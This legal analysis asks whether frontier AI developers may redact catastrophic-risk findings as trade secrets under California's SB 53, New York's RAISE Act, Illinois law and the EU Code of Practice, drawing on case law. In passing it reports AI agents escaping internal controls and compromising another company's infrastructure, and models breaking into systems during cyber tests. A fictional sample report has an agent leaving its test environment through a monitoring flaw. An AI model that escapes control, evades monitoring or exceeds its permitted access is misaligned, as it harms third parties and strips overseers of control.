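# Whether catastrophic risk findings about frontier AI models qualify as trade secrets

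## The findings, and the laws that ask for them

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, run a serious cyberattack with no human in charge, or escape its developer's control. A catastrophic risk finding is any evaluation result, risk assessment or incident fact from this testing that bears on whether the model could cause mass casualties or very large damage.

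California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have adopted rules that require the largest developers to publish some of their findings about catastrophic risk and send others to a government office. The three state laws also let a developer redact trade secrets from what it publishes. A trade secret is, roughly, information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. A developer may lawfully redact a finding of danger if it qualifies, but otherwise needs another reason to do so.

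### Four kinds of information

Most findings begin with a test. Testers pick a danger, write tasks that stand in for the hard steps toward it, and try to get the model's best performance by using better prompts, extra tools or more attempts. This last step is called elicitation, and it matters because a model that fails a carelessly run test may still have the ability. The testers then score the output and compare the score with those of human experts or earlier models, or with a danger threshold that the company set beforehand. An *evaluation result* is the score, or just the fact that the model crossed the threshold. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to documenting the tasks, scoring, elicitation and comparisons as well as the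 results.

A *risk assessment* is the developer's reasoned judgement of how likely and how severe a harm is, given the test results and the safeguards. The assessment can be reassuring even when a test score is worrying, if the developer believes that its filters stop the dangerous answers or that few people will have access to the model. Developers that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* have to justify why they consider a risk acceptable, give details of their safety margins and name the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Because these are all arguments, an outsider with the same score might reach a different conclusion.

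*Incident facts* come from events and cover what happened, when, to whom and with what effect. In the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) report that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an escape by some of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude models broke into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests.

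The remaining kind of information is the *method*, meaning the test questions, prompting techniques, tools, safeguards or engineering that produced a finding or fixed a problem. A method is different from a finding, but the two can easily appear on the same page, and a reader may need to know some of the method to understand the finding. To interpret a score of 71%, for example, a reader needs some idea of what was on the test.

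### A sample report

The following developer report is fictional, including its figures and dates. It gives one line to each item that a real internal document would cover at greater length.

1. The model gives novices substantial help toward making a biological weapon, and it crosses the company's danger threshold.
2. On the company's private test of this ability the model scored 71%. Its predecessor scored 38%.
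3. The test questions and the prompting setup.
4. The risk from internal use of the model is moderate, for the reasons given.
5. The planned training schedule.
6. On 3 March an agent left its test environment and entered another company's server.
7. The cause was a flaw in the monitoring software.
8. The engineering fix.

Lines 3, 5 and 8 are headings for longer passages, so line 3 means the questions themselves. Lines 1 and 2 are evaluation results, line 4 is a risk assessment (internal use is the developer's own use of the model inside the company), and line 6 is an incident fact. Lines 3 and 8 are methods. Line 7 is harder to classify because the cause of an event is part of what happened, but a detailed enough account of the flaw would also describe the monitoring software, which is a method. Line 5 is included for comparison. It is the sort of plan a company would keep from its rivals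 even if the model were harmless, and it has nothing to do with catastrophic risk.

### California's SB 53

California legislated first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, which the governor signed on 29 September 2025. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

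The definition of catastrophic risk in the act is long, and each part of it narrows what a developer has to disclose. The risk must be foreseeable and material. It must be a risk that the developer's work on the model, or anyone's use of it, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of the following:

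- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

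What a large developer must do with a finding depends on whether it deploys the model, which means making it available to outsiders for use. When it deploys a new model, it must publish a transparency report no later than the release. The report must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Lines 1 and 2 of the sample belong in this report. If the model never leaves the company, no transparency report is due. The developer sends the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives these filings, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Line 4 goes to that office, and the public doesn't see it because the legislature exempted these summaries from the state's public-records act.

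Any frontier developer, large or not, must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use. It does not require a root cause or a fix, so the developer could keep lines 7 and 8 inside the company.

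Line 6 might stay there too. The California Legislature listed four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers that training sets and that make the model what it is) or tampers with them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or bodily injury results;
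- the model deceives its own developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

An agent that enters a stranger's server and hurts nobody can only fall under the last of these, and line 6 doesn't show whether the agent deceived anyone. Federal law probably wouldn't cover the event either. Merken and Scarcella explain that a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to make it public unless there is a data breach, harm to consumers, an effect on investors or an industry-specific rule. However, a listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors.

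A developer that publishes a document to comply with these transparency duties may make redactions "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other law. It must describe the character and justification of each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. As worded, this rule covers only documents the developer publishes, so it gives no right to redact the summaries sent to the Office of Emergency Services.

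SB 53 mentions trade secrets in four provisions without defining the term, which is a bit surprising because the act defines "property", "affiliate" and "model weight". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put the act into practice, describes the act's aim as generating evidence about AI risks to inform later policy. Because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise, the act relies on them to disclose the evidence while public bodies check their claims. Every redaction removes some of that evidence, and the undefined term "trade secret" determines how much a developer may redact.

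### New York, Illinois and the European Union

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison for the American Enterprise Institute, finds that all three state laws centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It argues that mandated transparency is the place to begin because AI moves too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The three laws also share a computing threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's 10^25, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

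The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 as Article 44-B of the General Business Law. It repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk and its redaction rule almost word for word, and it too leaves "trade secret" undefined. The clearest difference is the reporting deadline. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred, and the lawyers Pozza, Scott and White list this deadline among the act's marked differences from California's law. The maximum penalty is also higher, at $3 million for a repeated violation compared with $1 million in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can consider further publication requirements, including for information about an incident after it happens. Those requirements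 could one day cover lines 7 and 8.

Illinois went further on outside checks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to examine whether they comply. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, recounts that New York's legislature had passed a similar audit duty, which was dropped in later negotiations. The Illinois auditor may read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published. The developer may insist on safeguards, such as review on its own premises and limits on note-taking, to protect its "trade secrets and confidential business information".

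That phrase is worth noticing, because the redaction rule in the same act mentions trade secrets alone. The Illinois General Assembly evidently knew of a wider category of business information and did not make it a ground for redaction. The audit report itself has an odd feature. The developer publishes a redacted copy, and the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general get a redacted copy as well, even on request. Here a claim of trade secrecy can keep information from the regulator, which the other two states' rules on publication don't contemplate. (Another clause exempts any *unredacted* audit report in the state's hands from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to get hold of some.)

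The European arrangement is nearly the reverse, with the regulator seeing almost everything and the public seeing a summary. The AI Act places duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a group the European Commission describes as small. According to the timetable in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Signing the Code of Practice is optional, and developers can show compliance in other ways. Adhering to the Code doesn't conclusively prove compliance.

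A developer that signs the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it places the model on the market, "without redactions" unless national security law requires them. The report contains all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, an account of how the testers ran and scored each test and elicited the model's capabilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office would therefore get lines 1 and 2 in full and much of line 3. It would also get an outline of line 5, since developers must describe at a high level the techniques and assets they intend to use on the model over the next six months.

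The developer reports incidents to the AI Office within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The intrusion in line 6 would plausibly count as a cybersecurity breach if it was serious enough. The first report must include the chain of events and the developer's response, and a root cause analysis follows later, so the regulator would receive at least the substance of lines 7 and 8. The developer also publishes a summarised version where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. It may remove "sensitive commercial information", a phrase that looks broader than "trade secret" and that the Code doesn't define either.

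### What turns on the label

In the American states, trade secret status most immediately affects what a developer may redact. A developer that can call line 2 a trade secret may black out the two scores and add a note explaining why. If it can't, the other grounds for redaction are still available. Those grounds matter more than trade secrecy for line 3, because a set of questions about weapon-making should be kept from the public whoever owns it. But an attacker seems unlikely to learn anything useful from the 71% figure, so the developer would probably have to rely on trade secrecy to redact line 2.

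A developer could also avoid the trade secret question by keeping its summary vague. The state laws require summaries of results but don't specify how detailed they must be. It might write that the model "performed considerably better than its predecessor" and leave out the scores. Because this isn't a redaction, the developer doesn't have to justify it. The summary still can't be materially false or misleading, which all three acts forbid. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, the legal scholar Hattingh (2025) wrote that the draft state bills of that year also gave developers much latitude over what to include in their published safety protocols and how to frame it.

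Trade secret status matters less in public-records law than one might expect. Anyone can ask a government office for its documents, and trade secrecy is a common reason for refusal, but the three states have exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries as a class. An office can therefore withhold line 4 from a reporter without anyone showing that it is a trade secret. The status still matters when officials want to publish information themselves. Starting in 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on incidents, in anonymous and aggregated form, and the California Legislature barred it from including anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. If line 7 is a trade secret, the office may have to withhold information about a flaw that other developers share.

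For an employee who takes line 1 to a newspaper, the label can decide what kind of lawsuit follows. The owner of a trade secret can sue a person who discloses it without permission, while for other confidential information the company would have to lean mainly on its contract with the employee. (California and Illinois protect certain employees who report dangers to the authorities, which a newspaper is not.)

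The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property, and trade secrets count as property, so the government could face claims for compensation if a future law forced developers to publish theirs. Hattingh expects such a claim to depend on whether the developer could reasonably have expected secrecy, and worries that a blanket exemption for trade secrets today would help create that expectation.

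All of these consequences grow with the number of findings that qualify as trade secrets, and Hattingh thinks that number could be large. Knowledge of what does not work may be a trade secret. So may the fact that a developer has achieved a particular capability, if the company treats it as secret and would lose its competitive edge by revealing it. On that reading, a developer could try to redact line 1, which the public has most reason to read. None of the three acts defines a trade secret, so a court would have to use the definition in general trade secret law to decide whether the redaction was allowed.

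## The definition of a trade secret, part by part

A California court judging a redaction under SB 53 would probably start from section 3426.1(d) of the state's Civil Code, which defines a trade secret for lawsuits over stolen business information (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The definition formally governs only its own title of the code, and a court doesn't have to apply it to an AI safety law, but it is the most obvious choice.

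California adapted its definition from the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that a conference of state commissioners approved in 1979 and amended in 1985. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, publishes the model law with the drafters' comments. *Independent Economic Value* (Hrdy, 2023) notes that every state except New York has adopted some version, so an Illinois court would begin from much the same words. Federal law has its own definition, in section 1839(3) of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. Congress wrote it for a 1996 criminal statute and amended it in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which lets owners sue in federal court. *Abandoning Trade Secrets* (Hrdy and Lemley, 2021) quotes a Senate committee report in which the committee said it intended no meaningful difference from the state definitions.

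New York is the exception because its courts still use a 1939 definition from the First Restatement of Torts, a summary of case law. Under that definition, the owner must use the information in its business, and the information must give it an advantage over competitors who don't know or use it. The definition also excludes information about "single or ephemeral events" in the business. New York's redaction rule could therefore give different results from California's, even though the two rules share wording. A plan that the company has not yet put into effect, such as the training schedule in line 5 of the sample report, fits the Uniform Act's definition better than the Restatement's.

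Europe had no common definition until the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016), as Dubey (2026), in *Trade Secret Protection in the European Union*, explains. The directive repeats, almost unchanged, the three requirements in Article 39 of TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that binds members of the WTO, the World Trade Organization. Side by side, the main phrases are:

| | Federal | Uniform Act | California | EU and TRIPS |
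|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of information | "all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic, or engineering information" | "information, including a formula, pattern, compilation, program, device, method, technique, or process" | Same as the Uniform Act | "information" |
| What makes it secret | Not "generally known" and not "readily ascertainable through proper means" | Not "generally known" and not "readily ascertainable by proper means" | Not "generally known" | Not "generally known among or readily accessible to" the relevant people |
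| Who must not know it | "another person who can obtain economic value" from it | "other persons who can obtain economic value" from it | "the public" or "other persons who can obtain economic value" from it | "persons within the circles that normally deal with the kind of information" |
| Value | "independent economic value, actual or potential" | Same | Same | "commercial value because it is secret" |
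| Owner's effort | "reasonable measures" | "efforts that are reasonable under the circumstances" | Same as the Uniform Act | "reasonable steps under the circumstances" |

### Any kind of information

Almost any kind of information can be a trade secret. The federal list also mentions plans, prototypes, procedures and codes, and it covers information "whether tangible or intangible", so a conclusion that nobody has written down could qualify. The Uniform Act's list is shorter, but the word "including" shows that its items are only examples. The Act's drafters also meant it to cover negative information, such as expensive research proving that a process will not work.

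Trade secret law, unlike copyright, does not exclude plain facts. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, lets facts qualify if they meet the rest of the definition. A customer list is a collection of facts, and Hrdy and Lemley cite a 2007 case in which a federal court in Maryland treated a lawn-care company's customer lists as trade secrets. Under copyright, a newspaper owns its wording of a story, but anyone may retell the event. Article 9(2) of TRIPS, reproduced in the Japan Patent Office's *TRIPS Agreement*, similarly extends copyright to expressions but not to "ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts".

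All eight lines of the sample report therefore pass this part of the test. Calling the agent's entry into another company's server "just a fact" doesn't defeat a redaction of line 6, and lines 1 and 2 pass even though they concern safety. Article 39(3) of TRIPS protects undisclosed test data that governments require before they approve certain new drugs and farm chemicals. Governments must protect the data against disclosure "except where necessary to protect the public", or unless they take steps to prevent unfair commercial use. That clause doesn't cover AI models, but it shows that the negotiators thought the results of product tests could deserve secrecy, and that the public's safety could be a reason to end it.

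Under the EU and TRIPS definitions, the test is also whether information is secret "as a body or in the precise configuration and assembly of its components". A document can therefore be secret as a whole even when outsiders know many of the items in it. A developer could use this to defend the secrecy of the long chain of reasoning behind line 4, parts of which might be common knowledge among safety researchers. It would be much less useful for justifying the redaction of a single sentence that rivals already know.

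### What counts as secret

Information is not a trade secret if the main people who could profit from it already know it, even if the general public does not. The Uniform Act's drafters give the example of a method of casting metal that the public has never heard of but that foundries know well. Suppose line 7 describes a flaw in monitoring software that several frontier developers use, and they have already warned each other about it. The developer could not then rely on the public's not knowing about the flaw.

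Publication normally ends secrecy permanently. Kilpatrick's *Gen AI*, a law firm's article on how generative AI affects trade secrets, finds that posting information on the internet "almost certainly" destroys its protection, except in rare cases where the posting was so brief or obscure that competitors probably missed it. A developer that published the 38% score when it released the earlier model could not redact that half of line 2 now.

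Unpublished information can also fail the test if outsiders could easily work it out. The federal and uniform definitions call such information "readily ascertainable". The drafters' comment mentions information available in trade journals and reference books, and products that can be readily copied once on the market. Outsiders must be able to obtain the information by proper means, which under federal law include "reverse engineering, independent derivation, or any other lawful means". However, the information can remain a trade secret if the reverse engineering is long and expensive.

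The phrase matters for AI because outsiders can test a model once its developer has released it. The European directive lists "testing" a publicly available product as a lawful way to acquire a trade secret. An outside laboratory with access to the model in line 1 could run its own study and find that novices get substantial help toward a biological weapon. It could not recover the 71% in line 2 without the company's private questions, and it could not learn the training schedule through any amount of testing. This objection is therefore strongest against line 1, though only after release. Even then, the developer could reply that a serious study with human novices takes months and a lot of money, so the answer isn't "readily" available.

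A developer might also try to forbid such testing in its terms of use. The European directive allows parties to restrict reverse engineering by contract, within the limits of other law. In the United States, the developer could cite *Compulife v. Newman* (2024), which Kilpatrick describes. A federal appeals court held that a competitor used improper means when it copied part of Compulife's code and used a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The case seems a poor match for an evaluator who pays for access and sends questions through the ordinary interface, but it shows that collecting information can be improper even when access is open.

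California left "readily ascertainable" out of its definition of a trade secret. A defendant can still argue that the information was easy to discover, but the omission changes what the defendant must show.

### Value that comes from secrecy

To qualify, information must be worth something because others don't know it. Hrdy and Lemley trace this requirement to the older idea of a competitive advantage and describe it as a low bar, because the advantage only has to be "more than trivial". A company's secret practice of painting racing stripes on its factory equipment would fail, an example they take from the lawyer James Pooley. Line 5 would pass easily, since a rival that knew the training schedule could time its own release to come first.

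The bar is low, but it still excludes some things that are important to their owner. Proskauer's *People v. Laiwala* (2004) summarizes a California criminal case about an engineer who took a "master key" from a company that worked on DVD copy protection. A court reversed his conviction because the prosecution had not shown that the key had value to anyone else, and so had not proved that it was a trade secret. The licensor could have deactivated the key, leaving an outsider with nothing to exploit.

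A trade secret can also lose its value. Hrdy and Lemley argue that a trade secret ends when its owner no longer gets value from keeping it, and they quote a court's remark that in some industries "obsolescence is measured in seasons and not years". Frontier AI looks like one of those industries. A score that interests rivals in the month of release may be worth nothing to them after two more generations of models. SB 53 sets no date for reconsidering a redaction, so information may well stay redacted after it stops being a trade secret.

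The definitions differ most on whose ignorance makes the information valuable. Until 2016, the federal text, preserved in the U.S. Code (2011), referred to value from information not being known to "the public". Congress replaced those words with a phrase covering anyone else who could profit from disclosing or using the information. California's definition mentions both groups and can be read in two ways. A developer could argue that value from the public's ignorance is enough, so line 1 qualifies if publishing it would drive customers away. Or the definition may mean that information doesn't qualify if either the public or the trade generally knows it. Scholars and courts disagree about whether avoiding the loss of customers or reputation is the right kind of value.

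Recital 14 of the European directive is more helpful to developers, because it treats information as having commercial value where, for example, unlawful disclosure would probably harm the holder's "business or financial interests, strategic positions or ability to compete". Read alone, that would cover almost any bad news about a model. But recitals explain a directive and cannot override its articles, and Article 2 requires the information to have value *because* it is secret. The recital also calls for a "legitimate interest" in confidentiality. A developer may have one in keeping its test questions from rivals, but it would be harder to show one in keeping buyers unaware of a danger.

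### Reasonable measures, stamps and agreements

The last part of the definition, reasonable efforts to keep the information secret, should be the easiest for a frontier developer to satisfy. The Uniform Act's drafters mention telling employees that a trade secret exists, limiting access to people who need to know, and controlling entry to the plant. They don't expect extreme or very expensive precautions. They cite a 1970 case in which someone photographed a half-built DuPont chemical plant from an aircraft to learn its secret process. The court did not expect DuPont to put a roof over the construction site. The owner may also share a secret with employees and licensees under controlled conditions, so a developer doesn't automatically lose protection by giving its results to outside evaluators under a duty of confidence.

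Careless companies do lose trade secret protection. Kilpatrick describes a 2010 decision against the insurer Nationwide, which kept customer information in a password-protected database but left the same information unprotected in paper files. A developer could make the same mistake by restricting access to its evaluation database but sharing the scores in an open chat with contractors.

Precautions are so easy to take that they prove little about the information itself. Richard Dole, one of the Uniform Act's drafters, said mailing lists "may be stamped 'secret'" and still not be important enough to confer a competitive advantage. In *Yield Dynamics v. TEA Systems*, a California case from 2007, a software company argued that the court should infer that its code was valuable because it had kept the code confidential and made employees sign non-disclosure agreements. The court refused. The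 record didn't show whether the company had thought this particular code valuable or had just applied a "blanket policy of nondisclosure" to everything.

Hrdy and Lemley think that decision was right, and they complain that other courts accept stamps and blanket agreements as evidence of value. Part of their argument is that stamping a document takes almost no money or effort, so a stamp is very weak evidence of what the owner believed, and the owner may be wrong about the value anyway. General precautions, such as badges at the door, also suggest only that something in the building is worth protecting, without identifying it. A lack of precautions is better evidence that information has little value, because a company that takes none probably doesn't think its information is worth much.

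A non-disclosure agreement can still bind the people who sign it, because section 3426.7 of the code (also on FindLaw) leaves contractual remedies intact whether or not a trade secret is involved. But even if every employee who knows about line 6 had signed one, that would not make line 6 a trade secret, so the agreements alone would not entitle the company to redact it from a report that SB 53 requires it to publish. Otherwise a developer could create its own exemption from the act by having its staff sign non-disclosure agreements.

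### Who has to prove what

The person who claims a trade secret normally has to prove that it is one. California's standard jury instruction, Justia's *CACI No. 4402. “Trade Secret” Defined* (2007), requires the plaintiff to show that the information was secret, that it had actual or potential value because it was secret, and that the plaintiff made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. On 14 July 2026, a federal appeals court that covers California explained that federal law adds to that burden.

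In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that the federal statute required Comet to prove that its information was not readily ascertainable. Three senior engineers had left Comet, which makes components used to manufacture computer chips, for its rival XP. They took thousands of confidential documents and delivered designs and a development plan for XP's new products in nine days. A jury awarded Comet $40 million, but the appeals court reversed the judgment and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told the jury that XP had to prove the information was readily ascertainable.

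The mistake came from the difference between the two definitions. In California, ready ascertainability is a defence that the defendant must prove. Comet had sued under both state and federal law, and when it dropped its state claims mid-trial, the judge left the instruction unchanged.

Comet argued that proving the information was valuable also proved that outsiders could not readily discover it. The Ninth Circuit disagreed: "Information can be secret without being useful or useful without being secret." It also did not matter that XP had plainly used stolen documents, because the jury had to decide what another expert in the field could have learned by proper means. XP's expert had testified that anyone could open up competing products and measure them, and that public patents disclosed some of the design concepts. Comet answered that nobody could learn its material properties or manufacturing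 variation that way. Comet's expert called the company's performance test data "the key" to choosing the right components. A test result can therefore be valuable to a rival because the rival can use it to decide what to build.

Judge Bumatay, one of the three judges, dissented. He agreed that the instruction was wrong but thought Comet's evidence was so strong that a properly instructed jury would probably have reached the same verdict. Comet has since asked the Supreme Court for more time to contest the Ninth Circuit's decision.

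A claimant must also identify its secret, because nobody can show that information is already public without knowing which information is in dispute. In California, the claimant must do this "with reasonable particularity" before it starts demanding related evidence from the other side, according to the rule quoted in Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Apply California's Reasonable Particularity Requirement*. The federal rule allows more time. In *Quintara v. Ruifeng*, a 2025 dispute between two DNA-sequencing companies, a trial judge applied California's standard to a federal claim and struck nine of the plaintiff's eleven alleged secrets, as IPWatchdog's *Ninth Circuit Says District Court Abused Its Discretion* (2025) reports. The appeals court reversed. Proskauer's *9th Circuit Clarifies DTSA Trade Secret Disclosure Requirements* explains that a federal plaintiff must still describe its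 secrets with "sufficient particularity", but whether it has done so is a question of fact for summary judgment or trial.

Farella Braun + Martel's *Who Bears the Burden of Proving Whether Trade Secrets Are Readily Ascertainable?* suggests that *Quintara* made it more attractive for plaintiffs to bring only federal claims, but that *Comet* may change this by highlighting the heavier burden of proof those claims carry.

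*Comet* also shows the problem with a broad claim. The company had described two of its secrets as "a vast library of information" and asked for a single sum for each. The court could not tell how much of the award was for things that outsiders could have measured themselves. A developer that labelled the whole evaluation chapter of its report a trade secret would have the same problem, because the chapter would contain the danger finding in line 1, the scores in line 2 and the test questions in line 3. To claim these with particularity, the developer would have to identify each one and explain what others could not have found out.

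These rules all come from lawsuits in which a company accuses somebody of theft. In a dispute over a redaction, the state's attorney general would sue, and the developer would defend itself by claiming a secret. Under the federal approach, a court could reasonably ask the developer to show that outsiders could not readily learn line 1 by testing the released model. California's approach fits less well because its defence, as the Ninth Circuit describes it, is for a defendant who actually obtained the information lawfully, and a redaction case has no such person. Read literally, California's approach would let a developer keep line 1 redacted even though any well-equipped laboratory could discover it, until one did so and made the result generally known.

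## Whether value from public ignorance counts

A developer has a commercial reason to redact line 1 of the sample report. If customers read that the model gives novices substantial help toward a biological weapon, some will cancel their contracts, and legislators may start asking questions. Scholars disagree about whether the money a company saves by keeping such a finding from the public can make it a trade secret.

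### The argument against trade secret status

The argument that it can't has three premises:

1. Information is a trade secret only if its value comes from being unknown to people who could profit by it.
2. The secrecy of a danger is valuable to a developer mainly because customers, regulators and the public don't know about it.
3. Trade secret law doesn't protect that sort of value.

If all three are true, line 1 is not a trade secret, however carefully the company guards it.

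Courts already require a trade secret's value to come from its secrecy. *Court Evaluates Evidence of a Trade Secret's Independent Economic Value* (Hecht, Brooke and Moran, 2023) describes *Synopsys v. Risk Based Security*, in which a federal appeals court rejected a company's acquisition price and revenue as evidence that its claimed secret was valuable, because nothing tied those figures to the secret. A frontier developer likewise couldn't prove the value of line 1 by citing its own valuation.

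But line 1 might well pass that test. If customers would leave on learning of the danger, the company does earn more because the danger is secret. Its problem is the kind of value it has. *The Value in Secrecy* (Hrdy 2022) sorts weak claims into four "value failures": amount (the value may be trivial), causation (it may not come from secrecy), type (it may be of the wrong kind) and timing (it may be out of date or purely speculative). A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, based on a draft of the article, illustrates causation with a password. A password's secrecy is important but gives the owner no edge over rivals, whereas the secrecy of a sauce recipe does. The review also mentions that one court protected religious scriptures as trade secrets and another did not, so courts haven't settled which types of value count.

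*Trade Secrecy's Information Paradox* (Buccafusco, Masur and Varadarajan, 2025) summarizes Hrdy's view as being that value in market competition should count, but not reputational value. Hrdy applied this view to safety on the intellectual property blog Written Description (2025), arguing that the mere fact that a plane is unsafe or an algorithm biased is not a trade secret, although the plane's design or the algorithm may be. She concedes that this is debatable.

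One of her reasons, that such negative facts play no role in a company's business operations, doesn't carry over well to AI. A developer that learns line 1 will probably act on it by adding filters or delaying the release. A better reason for denying protection is that a rival would gain little from knowing line 1, though that claim depends on the evidence and could turn out to be false.

The premise about what the law protects rests partly on the requirement's origin in competitive advantage, which Hrdy and Lemley trace, and partly on its purpose. *The Vanishing Economics of Trade Secret Value* (Dickinson 2026) explains that information can earn its owner unusually high profits only while prospective competitors cannot use it, so the relevant value is the profit from delaying their entry and imitation. A hidden danger is profitable because buyers pay more than they would if they knew about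 it, which doesn't depend on keeping competitors from imitating anything.

This second way of making money is hard to defend as a reward for innovation. The law professor Morten argues that secrecy about a technology's safety and reliability can harm markets, because buyers who don't understand these properties can't tell what the technology is worth. But he is criticizing trade secrecy in its current, expanded form, so he evidently doesn't think today's law reliably excludes such information from protection.

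### The pesticide footnote

The best authority for the argument is a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had to register its pesticides with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and submit health, safety and environmental data that had cost the company more than $23.6 million to produce. In 1978 Congress allowed the agency to disclose most such data to the public and to consider one company's data when judging a later applicant's product. Monsanto sued, arguing that the government was taking its property without compensation.

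In deciding what Monsanto stood to lose, the justices said the value of its trade secrets lay in "the competitive advantage over others" that it enjoyed because nobody else had the data. They considered it irrelevant that Monsanto could still use the data after disclosure to develop new products or to register old ones abroad.

Under footnote 15, the owner may have a claim for a taking if disclosure lets a competitor register its product more easily or improve its own technology. If disclosure instead reveals harmful side effects of the owner's product and sales fall, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the loss comes from "a decrease in the value of the pesticide to consumers", not from the destruction of an edge over competitors. That loss therefore "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret".

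That passage brings line 1 to mind. All eight justices who took part in the case joined the passage, including Justice O'Connor, who dissented on a different point.

### How far the footnote reaches

A developer's lawyer would answer that footnote 15 distinguishes between losses for the purpose of compensation and doesn't define which documents are trade secrets. A study might qualify as a trade secret because rivals could use it, and its disclosure might also frighten customers. Under the footnote, the owner could then claim for losses caused by rivals using the study but not for losses caused by customers' fear, and the study would still have been a trade secret.

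The justices also never examined whether Monsanto's data qualified. The two sides had stipulated that much of it contained or related to trade secrets under the 1939 Restatement, which Missouri followed. That definition refers to an advantage over "competitors", while the federal and uniform definitions cover persons who can obtain economic value from the information. The passage about side effects is also hypothetical, because no finding of harm was in dispute. Lower courts take such remarks seriously but aren't bound by them.

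The history of the pesticide law also helps developers. In 1972 Congress barred the EPA from disclosing trade secrets without defining them. The agency argued that the term covered little more than formulas and manufacturing processes. Companies sued, and several courts ruled that any data, including health and safety data, could qualify if it met the Restatement's definition. Those rulings kept much of the evidence behind the agency's decisions from the public until Congress changed the law in 1978. Nothing in *Monsanto* suggests that safety data can never be a trade secret.

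Still, a rival could register its own pesticide by relying on Monsanto's studies instead of repeating them, and AI findings mostly lack such a use. None of the three American state laws requires a developer to get a model approved before release, so a rival has no application for approval in which to use the scores in line 2. The developer would have to show that the scores could help a rival improve its technology or its plans.

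The justices began the footnote with a general statement that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors, and derived their point about compensation from it. A judge in a redaction case could adopt the general statement without deciding anything about takings. The statement fits best in New York, where courts still use the Restatement. It also fits the federal definition reasonably well, particularly since Congress removed the words "the public" in 2016. In California, the judge would first have to deal with a definition that still contains those words.

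### Harms as secrets

Companies rarely argue in public that they want to hide a harm because it would embarrass them. Graves and Katyal's *From Trade Secrecy to Seclusion* (2021) collects cases in which companies, or officials acting for them, instead described facts about harm as competitive information. Graves and Katyal think trade secrecy is becoming "trade seclusion", a general tool for concealment, and that claimants too often treat the wish to avoid reputational harm as an intellectual property right.

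Graves and Katyal's clearest example is workplace injuries. The Center for Investigative Reporting, a news organization, asked the US Department of Labor for injury records that employers had filed. The department resisted, using arguments that the companies supplied. They argued that a competitor might use the records to work out an employer's head count and flow of orders, or to estimate its insurance costs and so win a bid, and that Amazon's injury trends at individual warehouses were sensitive. The department also warned that release would harm employers' reputations. Graves and Katyal think the real aims were to protect those reputations and to discourage labor organizing.

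The courts ordered disclosure or rejected the department's arguments, mainly because its regulations already let employees see the records and share them freely. The cases arose under public-records law, and the judges didn't have to decide whether injury figures can have the value that a trade secret requires.

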